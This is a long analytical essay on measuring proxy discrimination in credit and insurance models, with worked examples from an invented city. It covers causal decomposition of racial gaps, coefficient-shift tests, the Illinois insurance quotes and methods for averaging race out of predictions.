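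The method can assign zip codes a contribution of zero even when loan officers look at nothing else. Suppose nobody steers buyers any more, so that family history accounts for the whole link between race and address, and suppose officers consider only the address. Because the method puts family history first, reweighting on it closes the entire gap and leaves nothing to attribute to the zip code. The split shows where a correlation came from, but a lender that has to justify using the zip code needs to know how much it changed the lender's decisions.

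### What the threshold adds

Lenders rarely stop at a score. *Mind the Gap* measures what happens when they turn it into a yes or no. Let D be the decision, which is 1 if the score Ŷ is at least the threshold t and 0 otherwise. The margin complement is the difference between them for one person:

M = D − Ŷ

In the paper's example, an employer has been hiring 49% of women and 51% of men. A system that hires everyone whose estimated chance of being hired is at least 50% hires all the men and none of the women. The margin complement, which is the decision minus the estimated chance, is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Of the 100-point gap, 2 points come from past hiring and 98 from rounding the estimates to yes-or-no decisions.

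Because D = Ŷ + M for every individual, any effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement, and this holds along each path separately. Suppose the lender in the invented city trains a model on race and zip code, so that the model learns the officers' approval rates, and approves everyone with a score of at least 65%. The lender then approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south.

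| Path | Gap in scores | Change due to the threshold | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 points | −10 | 0 points |
| Indirect (steering) | 2 points | +8 | 10 points |
| Spurious (family history) | 6 points | +24 | 30 points |
| Total | 18 points | +22 | 40 points |

The threshold removed the direct effect of race, since Black and white neighbours now get the same answer, but it multiplied the effect of the address by five. The total alone doesn't show this, and an auditor who checked only for direct discrimination would see an improvement.

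*Mind the Gap* also proves that the gap in scores has the same direct, indirect and spurious parts as the gap in past outcomes, so the middle column of the table is the part that automation adds. The result holds for a model that minimises squared error and receives the protected attribute along with all the other inputs, but not for a blind model, which doesn't receive that attribute. If this lender's model received only the zip code, it would score northern applicants at 77% and southern applicants at 53%. The spurious effect on the scores would be 7.2 points instead of 6, because the zip-code scores would also include part of the officers' racial penalty.

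The paper suggests that a regulator who accepts a path as a business necessity should say how much disparity it accepts along that path. Under what the paper calls weak necessity, the score may reproduce the disparity in past outcomes along the path, but the threshold may not add to it. Under strong necessity, the threshold may add any amount. For the spurious path in the city, the disparity is 6 points under weak necessity and 30 under strong. It seems useful to ask regulators which standard they mean, since most people who defend a model by pointing to its accurate scores are implicitly choosing one.

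### Does race influence the zip code?

The invented lender recorded its applicants' family histories, but real lenders don't. Without that column, its records would show only that 70% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants live in the south, and the approval rates for each race in each half of the city. An analyst would have to decide which group of variables in the standard fairness model the zip code belongs in, and that choice changes the shares of the gap.

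| | Zip code as a common cause | Zip code as a mediator | Both, with family history on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Indirect effect | 0 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Spurious effect | 8 points | 0 points | 6 points |
| Total caused by race | 10 points | 18 points | 12 points |

If the law or a company policy excused back-door paths, this lender would be responsible for 10, 18 or 12 points of the gap on the same data, depending on the causal assumptions. When a model doesn't use race as an input, race causes either all of the gap in its scores or none of it. The zip-code model's 9.6-point gap between the groups is one example.

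The disagreement is over one unknown number, q, the share of Black applicants who would live in the south if they were white. An address in the south subtracts 20 points, so the spurious effect is 20 × (q − 0.3) points and the indirect effect is 20 × (0.7 − q). Treating the zip code as a common cause assumes that q is 70%, meaning that race made no difference to where anyone lives. An analyst who treats it as a mediator instead assumes that q is 30%, so that without the effect of race, Black applicants would be spread across the city exactly as white applicants are. In the city as described, q is 60%. No dataset contains q, because we can't observe where a Black applicant would have lived if they were white.

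Published examples differ in the causal role they give to addresses. *Mind the Gap* lists the zip code among the common causes when it introduces the standard fairness model. Zhang and Bareinboim treat location as a mediator in their hiring example but describe redlining as a case of confounding. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* makes a pupil's address a mediator between gender and failed classes. None of these papers justifies its choice at length.

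Both arrows probably exist, so there isn't one right answer even for a single lender. Address is a back-door variable for a 22-year-old who still lives where her parents chose to live. For a 50-year-old who has moved four times, it may be partly a mediator, because a refused mortgage or low pay due to discrimination at work may have limited where she could move. The lender can't tell from the application form which case applies.

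Some evidence can narrow this down. If Black and white people who grew up in the same neighbourhood, with similar incomes, end up living in different places, race (or something closely tied to it) is influencing where they go. Steering shows up this way in the invented city's records with family history, where Black applicants are 10 points more likely to live in the south than white applicants with the same history. Tests in which paired buyers of different races visit the same estate agent give more direct evidence. Someone auditing a credit model usually has neither.

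Sorting a variable wrongly can do more damage than moving 8 points around. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* describes a program that calculates the effects from census data once the user has sorted the variables, and it applies the program twice to the gap between men and women in earning less than $50,000. With education as the common cause and working hours as the mediator, the gap is about 19 points, and about 16 of them are a direct effect of gender. With household relationship and native country as common causes, and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap is about 17 points, and 97% of it is spurious. (The raw gap shouldn't depend on the other variables, so the difference between 19 and 17 presumably comes from the way the program fits the data.)

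The second analysis attributes essentially the whole gap to relationship and concludes that there is no substantial discrimination. It gets the 97% figure by putting relationship in the wrong group of variables. The answers to the relationship question include "husband" and "wife", and being a man is part of what makes someone a husband, so relationship can't be a cause that gender doesn't influence. There are also practically no women among the husbands to compare with the men.

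### Can race be separated from address at all?

The number q represents where a Black applicant would live if she were white, and some scholars doubt that this idea makes sense. In a 2019 article, the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised counterfactual tests of discrimination for treating race as something like skin colour, a surface trait that a researcher could switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. She argued that such an experiment removes the differences that "the real lived institutions of racial orders" produced.

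If race is a social position, and not a trait that then has social effects, a causal arrow between race and address is wrong in either direction. In a redlined city, part of what it meant to be Black was that banks would not lend to you in most neighbourhoods, so on this view address partly constitutes race. Similarly, it makes no sense to ask how well a chess bishop would do if it stayed a bishop but moved like a rook, because a piece that moves like a rook is a rook. Measuring the spurious effect requires imagining a white applicant with a Black applicant's family history, and on this view nobody could say what that history would consist of.

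In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu grants that methods which trace the effect of race through mediators are better than methods that only switch a name on a résumé. But they require the analyst to specify a white counterpart. Hu gives the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, who doesn't get a callback from an employer. His counterpart might be a white student with a 3.7 at the same school, one with a 3.9 if the analyst adjusts for the racial gap in grades at that school, or one with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby if the analyst uses the national gap. Each of those gaps is a real statistic, and Hu can't see what fact would make one counterpart the fair one. Zip codes raise the same problem, since the white counterpart of a Black applicant in the south of a city might live next door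 or across the city.

She also suspects that the method is circular. Somebody has to mark each path as fair or unfair, and we keep the marks if the results match our moral judgements and change them if they don't. The diagram therefore follows from judgements we had already made about which outcomes are unjust. The causal question is also sometimes irrelevant. She argues that whether the health gap between Black and white Americans is unjust doesn't depend on how healthy Black people would have been in some imagined world.

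*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...*, a 2023 post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, summarises these objections. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, holds that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. One commenter on the post replies that this question is about the employer's intent, while the critics are asking about disparity.

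Another commenter responds with the example of an employer who bans high-volume hairstyles. The employer passes Pearl's test because he would discipline a white employee with an afro just as quickly, but the rule burdens Black employees more. The commenter adds that an employer can always name another factor to hold equal, such as dialect, dress or parents' birthplace, until no policy looks discriminatory.

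So appealing to intent defends the direct effect but little else. A better reply separates the arithmetic from its causal interpretation. The 6-point spurious effect is calculated from white approval rates and the two groups' family histories, all of which are on record. Someone who finds "if she had been white" meaningless can still accept that white applicants with the Black applicants' mix of family histories would have got loans 68% of the time. The direct effect only requires a loan officer to see a different race on the form, not a different life for the applicant, and a researcher can arrange that by sending out matched applications.

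The critics' strongest objection is therefore to dividing the remaining 8 points between steering and family history, and they seem to be right. The calculation can trace 6 of those points to where banks and landlords let earlier generations live, but it gives no reason to conclude that those points have nothing to do with race. The total of 8 doesn't depend on q or on any theory of race. An auditor could report it as the part of the gap that runs through the zip code, then ask the lender to justify using the zip code.

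Hu's charge of circularity is only partly fair. Deciding whether address is a bad reason to refuse a loan requires judgement, but judgement can't establish whether address accounts for one point of the gap or thirty, and the size of the effect affects what a judge should do about it.

### When common causes are missing from the data

The standard fairness model also assumes that the analyst has measured every common cause. Suppose the officers had ignored race but had been influenced by inherited wealth, which nobody recorded. The 10-point difference between Black and white applicants within each half of the city might then come entirely from wealth, along a back-door path, and the formula would still count it as a direct effect of race. An unmeasured common cause can also hide a real direct effect, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal either mistake.

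An analyst can calculate the full range of answers that the data allow. In the invented city, q is a share, so it lies between 0% and 100%. If the zip code is the only route from family history to approval, the spurious effect must lie between 6 points in favour of Black applicants and 14 points against them, which is a wide range for an 18-point gap. Most of the precision comes from a further assumption, that neither family history nor current treatment pushes Black applicants away from the south. This puts q between 30% and 70% and narrows the spurious effect to between 0 and 8 points against them.

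*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) automates this for more complicated graphs. A search program finds the causal graphs consistent with the data, including graphs with unmeasured common causes, and the analyst discards those that contradict common sense. The next step relies on a mathematical result that when the recorded variables take only a limited number of values, a hidden variable with a limited number of values can reproduce any data, and any effect, that a more complicated one could. For a hidden variable that affects four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough.

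The computer repeatedly draws hidden values for every person in the data, along with rules that turn those values into the recorded ones, and calculates the effect each time. The answer is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records and known true effects, every true effect fell within its range.

The paper then applies the method to COMPAS scores, with Y as a score above 5 out of 10.

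| Comparison | Total gap | Range for the spurious effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with all others | 25.4 points | 23.5 to 27.7 points |
| Defendants over 30 with younger ones | −20.2 points | −26.1 to 31.6 points |
| Men with women | 6.3 points | −12.8 to 15.2 points |

The ranges for age and sex include zero and are wide enough to be compatible with almost any explanation. The range for race is narrow because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score, either direct or through the charge or prior offences. Under that assumption, the whole gap has to be spurious, and the width of the range reflects little more than noise. The narrow range is therefore evidence about the data only if the graph is right.

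There is good reason to doubt it. *Mind the Gap* analysed scores from the same program, with prior offences as a mediator, and found that race had a direct effect on the scores but no detectable direct effect on actual reoffending. The two papers group defendants differently, and the 2025 one reduces age and prior offences to yes-or-no variables, which loses information. The conflict comes from choices about the graph and the variables that precede any calculation, not from rival schools, since Bareinboim is an author of both papers.

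The 2025 paper argues that a spurious path should count as unfair when Y is an algorithm's output and nobody knows everything that lies on the path. It therefore does not conclude that COMPAS treats race fairly, even though the scores pass the test of counterfactual fairness on its graph. In the paper's hypothetical example, the unmeasured common cause is the defendant's zip code, which an algorithm can take as an input or infer, and then use against Black defendants. If Y were actual reoffending, one might say that the spurious path is not unfair, because it isn't causal.

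That is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, and it matches what happened when a zip-code model turned loan officers' racial bias into a back-door gap. But the COMPAS ranges don't show that anything similar happened in Broward County. They are equally consistent with a program that relies on zip codes and one that relies on unemployment, family arrests or some other item missing from the published data. An auditor would have to examine the program's inputs to tell which.

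## Testing whether a model uses a proxy in place of race

Seeing a program's inputs would show whether it relies on the zip code, but not whether the zip code stands in for race, which is what people usually mean when they call it a proxy. Tschantz breaks this idea into three parts: the zip code can predict race, the model uses the zip code, and the model uses it because it predicts race.

An auditor can easily check the first two parts for the lender in the invented city. A guess at an applicant's race from the zip code is right 74% of the time, and changing the zip code on an application moves the score by 9.6 percentage points. But both parts can hold in cases that nobody would call proxy discrimination. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, used to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The test result is correlated with race and the prediction depends on the result,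 yet it would be odd to say the test stands in for race.

### Why the reason for the use is hard to test

One way to test whether a model uses zip code because it predicts race is to train the model on data where zip code predicts race and again on data where it doesn't. If zip code loses its weight the second time, the model was using it because of its link with race. Tschantz suggests this experiment but warns that there are many ways to break the link, which can lead to different results.

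In one version of the city's history, loan officers approved 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, wherever they lived. An auditor could break the link between race and zip code by shuffling the race column in the old records. The model never sees that column, so the zip code would keep its full weight, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that race had nothing to do with that weight. The auditor could instead work out what would have happened if both groups had lived evenly across the city before the officers decided. The officers would then have approved 60% of applicants in each zip code, and the model would have ignored the zip code. That gives the right answer, but the auditor has to know how the officers made their decisions, which would make the experiment unnecessary.

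The experiment also misses a lender who picked a learning algorithm in the hope that it would find a substitute for race.

Under the definition used by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, proxy discrimination occurs only when a practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it falls more heavily on a protected group. They describe a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information, but whose model gives weight to membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because members tend to carry the gene, so it would add little to the prediction among people with the same genes. A practical check is therefore to hold the protected attribute fixed and see whether the proxy still predicts the outcome.

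### Looking inside the model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, leave the reason out. They cut a trained model into a piece and a remainder. The piece might be the question "does this applicant live in one of these zip codes?", and the remainder takes the answer as an input. The model uses a proxy if some piece's answer is closely associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. They measure the association as

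d(P, A) = 1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

Here P is the piece's answer, A is the attribute, H(P, A) is the total uncertainty about both, and H(P | A) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the attribute is known. The measure is 0 if the answer and the attribute are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that replacing one person's answer with the answer of another person chosen at random would change the decision.

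If a lender in the invented city approves everyone with a score above 0.6, the association between zip code and race is 0.095 and the influence is 0.5. Both numbers depend only on the finished model and on who lives where, so they are the same whether the past officers based their decisions on race, family history or zip code.

The association has to run both ways, so the protected attribute must also predict the answer. Datta and colleagues point out that with enough inputs, any protected attribute can be predicted from all of them together, so a one-way rule would forbid most machine-learned models. The two-way requirement also allows harmless uses of zip codes. Suppose a bank lends in one mostly white zip code and one mostly Black one, and refuses applicants from another pair like them. Race can be predicted from an applicant's zip code, but not from whether the bank lends there.

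Looking inside the model can also reveal a proxy that isn't apparent from its decisions. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its discrimination by offering loans to people who don't much want one. Suppose it approves only the applicants from white zip codes who are keen to borrow and the applicants from Black zip codes who are reluctant to. If half of each group is keen, both groups have a 50% approval rate, but most of the people who take out a loan are white.

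They tried their method on three real datasets.

- They trained a model without gender on about 48,000 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Its first question was about household relationship, which gives away gender in most cases.
- A model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications had an association with gender of only 0.005, but its first question, about joblessness, had 0.020. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might have a good reason to ask about joblessness.
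- In the promotion exams behind a lawsuit by firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, the rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044. Its separate parts for lieutenants and captains had higher ones, 0.051 and 0.060.

Under their definition, a person must decide which proxies are acceptable. An auditor also needs the model's code, and the search can miss a proxy made up of many weak pieces. This gap matters because a few dozen weak fields can together reveal race accurately.

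### Intervening on the proxy

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* gives a definition that doesn't require cutting the model up. Setting someone's race is hard even to imagine, but setting a zip code is easier. An analyst labels some variable P as a proxy, and the model is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

The two definitions can disagree, because this one lets the model's other inputs respond when P changes. Tschantz gives the example of a score that adds two inputs, where the second falls by one whenever the first rises by one. Changing the first input affects the score if the second stays fixed, but changing it in the real world has no overall effect. Conversely, if a model uses only an applicant's bank branch, and people use the branch nearest home, changing where someone lives would change the score even though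 the zip code isn't an input.

In the invented city, moving applicants from the north to the south lowers their scores, so the lender fails this test regardless of what the officers relied on. But this result assumes that the zip code counts as a proxy. The paper requires a proxy to be a descendant of the protected attribute, and its graph criterion checks for a directed path from the attribute through the proxy to the score. The graph A ← C → Z → Ŷ has no directed path from race to the zip code, so the zip code doesn't qualify and the lender passes, however heavily its model penalises the south.

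Tschantz thinks this requirement conflicts with the ordinary idea that a proxy is something that predicts its target. His example is an employer who wants to avoid workers with expensive healthcare. Asking applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts would be a reasonable proxy, as Walmart found. Willingness and low healthcare costs are connected by a back-door path, since good health causes both and neither causes the other. Yet few people would deny that the employer is using a proxy.

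Dropping the descendant requirement would fix this, since race does not appear in the formula. Analysts would then need another limit on what they can label a proxy, and correlation with the protected attribute is the natural choice. Even so, the formula can't show why the model gives weight to the zip code.

### Adding race and watching the weight

The coefficient-shift test comes closer to showing why a model uses the zip code. The analyst fits past outcomes first on the zip code alone, then on the zip code and race together. If race was the only thing missing from the first fit, the zip code's weight in the second fit reflects only its own effect, and the drop in that weight between the two fits is the part that was standing in for race.

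The three invented histories give different results, although they produced identical models. The table shows each penalty in percentage points.

| | Officers went by race | Officers went by family history | Officers went by zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the southern zip code, without race in the regression | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Penalty for the southern zip code, with race in the regression | 0 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
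| Penalty for being Black, with both in the regression | 20 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Share of the zip-code penalty that disappears | 100% | 17% | 0% |

The middle column reflects the fact that race and zip code are both evidence about family history, even though the officers ignored both. Of the 370 Black applicants in the south, 360 come from families that older institutions had confined there, compared with 40 of the 130 Black applicants in the north. The officers therefore approved 54.3% of Black applicants in the south and 62.3% in the north. The gap among white applicants was also 8 points, from 57.7% to 65.7%. Adding race accounts for some of the information about family history in the zip code, but not most of it.

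### What a shift can and can't show

If the whole weight disappears, the zip code was useful only because of its link with race, as in Prince and Schwarcz's Facebook example. A partial shift is much harder to interpret. If a fourth set of officers had taken 3.4 points off for being Black and 8.0 points off for living in the south, they would have approved exactly the same share of each race in each zip code as the officers who used family history. The 17% shift is therefore equally consistent with officers who discriminated by race and officers who never considered it.

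The weight that remains isn't necessarily legitimate either. In the family-history version, adding family history to the regression would cut the zip code's penalty from 8.0 points to zero.

A lender may have discriminated by race even if the test finds no shift. Suppose the officers who went by zip code turned southerners down because the south was mostly Black. They treated everyone in the south alike, so an applicant's own race adds nothing once the regression includes the zip code, and the test misses the redlining. An auditor could get around this by also adding the racial mix of each neighbourhood, but that requires many zip codes, since with only two the mix and the zip code are the same variable.

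The result can also depend on the fitting method. Tschantz fits a model to two identical fields using ridge regression, which spreads weight across overlapping inputs. Each field gets a weight of 0.5 when both are present and 1 when it is alone, so an auditor could conclude that either field is a proxy for the other. A similar problem arises when race is estimated only from the zip code. The estimate is then 74% for every southerner and 26% for every northerner, so no regression can separate its effect from that of the zip code.

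Most importantly, the test has to use the outcomes that the model learned from, not the model's scores. The lender's score is an exact function of the zip code, so a regression of the scores on zip code and race gives race no weight and leaves the zip code at 9.6 points, whichever history is true. The 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of credit-based insurance scores avoided this problem by using insurance claims. An auditor who has only a company's prices can't do that.

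### Car insurance prices in Illinois

Huang and Hooker ran two tests on prices alone. They used quotes published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2017, from 34 car insurers in each of 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, the average premium was $482 a year, 35.5% more than the $356 average elsewhere. Insurers' average losses per vehicle were only 11.6% higher in those zip codes, according to the state's figures.

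The first test compared prices in the two kinds of zip code after adjusting for the state's risk figure and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. The estimated extra cost in the mostly non-white zip codes ranged from $34 to $158 a year, depending on the insurer. To pass, an insurer had to show both that its gap was within 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and that its price ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25. This puts the burden of proof on the insurer, whereas an ordinary significance test clears an insurer whenever the data are too limited to prove a gap.

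All 34 insurers failed, but the published confidence intervals show that 17 of them stayed within the limits for the price ratio and failed only on the dollar limit. So how bad the Illinois market looks depends a good deal on which tolerance a regulator picks.

Xin and colleagues found an unadjusted gap of about $32 a year in North Carolina, which is smaller than any of these. But they compared people rather than zip codes, and many Black voters live in mostly white zip codes, so their gap would be smaller even if insurers in both states priced the same way.

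The second test was the coefficient shift, with the state's risk figure as the suspected proxy. Huang and Hooker counted an insurer as using a proxy if the weight on risk changed by more than 10% when they added the racial make-up of the zip code, and if the change was statistically significant. The usual formula for significance treats the two weights as though they came from separate samples. Both come from the same prices, so most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Correcting for this cut the standard error of the change by 92% on average. For the insurer Farmers Automobile, a 22.2% shift went from 1.07 standard errors to 12.59. Under the usual formula, none of the 34 shifts was significant. With the correction all of them were, and 16 insurers exceeded the 10% limit. (Two passages in the paper give the number as 17, but its list has 16 names.)

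The correction looks useful for anyone who runs this test, but these results provide little evidence about proxies. Each shift equals the racial price gap multiplied by the strength of the link between race and risk across zip codes. That link is the same for every insurer because they all quoted for the same 923 zip codes. In the published figures, the shift is about 0.09 times the price gap for each insurer, with both in logarithms, so the second test mostly repeats the first.

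The test also divides by how strongly each insurer's prices respond to the state's risk figure, and this produces some strange results. Metropolitan Group charged about $120 more in the mostly non-white zip codes but passed because its shift was 9.3%, while USAA Casualty charged about $35 more and failed because its shift was 11.5%.

The risk figure is also a control variable the auditors chose, and the data don't show that the insurers used it. The insurance industry objected to ProPublica's original analysis, arguing that a statewide loss figure is a poor guide to any one company's risk. The figure also covers 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. If real risk in some of these zip codes was higher than the state's figure implies, part of the gap would be unrelated to race. Huang and Hooker present the study as an illustration of their method and don't draw conclusions about any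 company's intent.

### Colorado's draft rule

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a similar procedure in a 2023 draft regulation for life insurers. As Huang and Hooker describe it, an insurer first regresses its approvals or premiums on race and may include a limited set of approved controls. A racial gap counts against the insurer if it is statistically significant and larger than five percentage points in approvals, or 5% of the average premium.

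The draft also contains a coefficient-shift test. The insurer models its approvals or premiums using traditional underwriting factors and the newer kinds of data it uses, once with race included and once without. If the coefficient on any of the newer variables changes, that is evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. The draft sets no minimum size for the change, so even a trivial one would count.

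The larger problem is that the insurer's own formula determines approvals and premiums. If the regression includes every variable in that formula, in the right form, adding race changes nothing, no matter why the insurer chose those variables. Real formulas are more complicated than a linear regression, so adding race will usually change the results somewhat, but the change may reflect the regression's poor fit as much as any use of a proxy. Running the same test on claims would be more informative. The draft also tests only the newer variables, so it would miss a proxy among the traditional factors.

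New York's financial regulator proposed in 2024 that insurers identify the variables that cause differences in outcomes for protected groups. Huang and Hooker think a coefficient-shift test would meet this requirement. That seems generous, since coefficients can shift even if race has no causal effect.

### Whether being a proxy makes the use wrong

Even if an auditor could show that the zip code predicts race and that the model gives it weight for that reason, the auditor would still have to say what is wrong with using it. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that "proxy" has several reasonable descriptive meanings and that no fact makes one of them correct. She thinks people who argue about discrimination want to know whether to treat a decision based on the zip code as if it were based on race. Calling the zip code a proxy in this sense doesn't make the decision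 wrong, but it means concluding that the lender needs as strong a justification as it would for using race.

Hellman argues against relying on statistics alone with the example of a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and ends up excluding Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also predict income and wealth, so they would still predict repayment among people of the same race. She concludes that Prince and Schwarcz's definition doesn't cover this bank. But their definition is looser than she allows, because it only requires the zip code's usefulness to come "at least in part" from its link with race. A partial shift would then be enough, though it is uncertain what a partial shift means.

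In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson (2024) also tries to explain what makes a neutral feature a proxy. In Hellman's summary, Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of events that began with discrimination against their group. This account fits back-door paths well, because an applicant's address can be a proxy even if her own race didn't influence it, as long as discrimination against families like hers explains who lives there. Hellman objects that the account doesn't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. She adds that Johnson relies on moral intuitions about cases to decide which features are proxies, and so may be answering the moral question after all.

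Hellman's own answer combines two views. The first is that someone discriminates by race if race causes the treatment, whether or not anyone had race in mind, so an algorithm can use proxies. The second is that race and sex are protected because treating people differently by race or sex tends to express contempt, while sorting them by the first letter of their surname doesn't. A feature should therefore count as race or sex if using it tends to express similar contempt. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly counts. A university's preference for students whose parents didn't go to college doesn't, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. Lending by zip code falls in between, and she thinks it plausibly counts because people associate it with redlining.

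Her causal condition has the same trouble with back-door paths as the graph criterion. To show that zip codes meet it, she assumes that race affects where people live, either directly or through income and wealth. If race and address are linked only through family history, race doesn't cause the refusal, and it is unclear whether a shared cause would satisfy the condition. Yet refusing the same neighbourhoods would remind people of redlining just as much. Her account would be more consistent if any historical link counted.

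A second difficulty is that a weight hidden among hundreds of inputs may not express anything to anyone. Alexander and Cole, whose argument Tschantz summarises, hesitate to condemn hidden proxies partly because a practice that nobody notices can't reinforce bad attitudes. They admit that someone will probably notice in the end. Prince and Schwarcz have a better reply. They argue that laws against using certain traits exist to prevent particular outcomes, and that a proxy tends to produce the same outcomes. A southerner who is refused a loan loses just as much when the penalty is hidden in a model.

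The philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that some algorithmic cases are a third form of discrimination. On this view, no one would have to show that a zip code is close enough to race to count as race.

Hellman's idea of a heavier burden of justification is useful even without her theory of what protected traits express. It lets us use the coefficient-shift test to assess a lender's justification for using zip codes, a more modest aim than proving discrimination. If the zip-code weight disappears when race is added to the regression, the lender has no independent reason to offer for using zip codes. Even if the weight remains, the lender still has to explain what the zip code measures. A lender that can point to flood risk is in a much better position than one that can only report that the weight didn't change.

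## Removing a proxy's influence from predictions

A lender that can't explain what its zip-code weight measures could delete the zip code. That would work in the invented city, where the model has no other input and would give everyone the same score. Real lenders have more data. Suppose this one also records whether each applicant banks in the north or the south, and 90% of applicants use a branch on their own side of the city. While the zip code is in the model, the branch gets no weight because it adds nothing to the prediction. Once the lender deletes the zip code and retrains, the model uses the branch as a substitute and gives southern branches a penalty of 7.7 points, compared with 9.6 points for a southern zip code. With a threshold of 60%, the lender then approves 69% of white applicants, down from 74%, and 31% of Black applicants, up from 26%.

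Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) produced the same shift in a simulation in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. The outcome depended on a protected attribute with a weight of −1 and on two correlated inputs with weights of 1 each. When they forced a neural network to ignore the protected attribute, its weights on the other two inputs fell to about 0.5, because those inputs now also acted as proxies for it.

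Deletion also removes whatever the proxy legitimately contributed. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) compares two facts a health insurer might use. Native language can reveal race but has little to do with claims, so the insurer loses almost no accuracy by dropping it. Diabetes is more common in some racial groups, but it also raises medical costs directly, so prices that ignored it would be much less accurate. A zip code can resemble either. If the loan officers refused southerners because the south floods, deleting the zip code removes the one thing that mattered. The branch is a worse substitute, because it gives a tenth of applicants the score for the wrong side of the city.

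### Averaging race out

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method that keeps contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores but removes their proxy effects. They say it predicts better than restricting those variables outright. Lindholm and colleagues later arrived at essentially the same procedure for insurance prices and worked out its mathematics.

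The lender starts by doing what it normally must not do, which is to train the model with race included. The effect of race then goes to race, and the zip code keeps only what is left. To get race back out, the lender calculates each applicant's score once for every racial group and averages the results, using the same weights for everyone:

Ŷ(z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | Z = z, A = a) × P*(a), summed over the groups a.

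The weights P*(a) are usually each group's share of all applicants. A blind model averages over race too, although nobody tells it to. Its score for a zip code is

P(Y = 1 | Z = z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | Z = z, A = a) × P(A = a | Z = z).

The only difference is the weights, which here are the racial shares of the applicant's own zip code, so race affects the score even though it is not an input.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the three histories, in which past loan officers based their decisions on race, on family history or on zip code. Each cell gives the northern figure, then the southern one.

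| | Officers went by race | Officers went by family history | Officers went by zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past approvals, white applicants | 70%, 70% | 65.7%, 57.7% | 64.8%, 55.2% |
| Past approvals, Black applicants | 50%, 50% | 62.3%, 54.3% | 64.8%, 55.2% |
| Blind model's scores | 64.8%, 55.2% | 64.8%, 55.2% | 64.8%, 55.2% |
| Scores after averaging out race | 60%, 60% | 64.0%, 56.0% | 64.8%, 55.2% |

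If the officers based their decisions on race, averaging removes the whole zip-code penalty. The blind model scored southerners at 0.26 × 70% + 0.74 × 50% = 55.2%, while equal weights give everyone 60%. The zip code then no longer helps the lender choose between applicants, which is correct because it never affected their loans. If the officers based their decisions on zip code, averaging leaves the scores unchanged because race had no separate effect to remove.

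The formula has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, with zip code as the cause and race as the common cause. The averaged score therefore estimates an applicant's chance of approval if someone had set their zip code, provided that adjusting for race blocks every back-door path between zip code and approval. This condition fails when the officers based approvals on family history. Zip code had no effect on those approvals, yet it keeps 8.0 of its 9.6 points after averaging over race. A lender that had recorded family history could average over it too, and everyone would score 60%.

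### An insurance example, and who pays

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up health insurer. Women claim more often than men, and 85% of the smokers are women, compared with 30% of the non-smokers. An insurer that ignores sex expects 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. If it instead estimates claims for women and men separately within each smoking group, then averages them using the overall shares of women and men, these figures become 0.200 and 0.184. About 70% of the original gap between smokers and non-smokers therefore came from smoking acting as a proxy for sex.

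Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing* that charging everyone their expected claims brings in, on average, exactly enough to pay the claims. Averaged prices may not bring in enough. In this example, they would cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims, because sex makes a bigger difference among smokers than among non-smokers, and most smokers are women. The insurer could fix that by raising every price by 1.1%. The 2022 paper proposes similar corrections and argues that an insurer may use all the data, including sex, to work out the total it needs, since discrimination can arise only when it divides that total among its customers.

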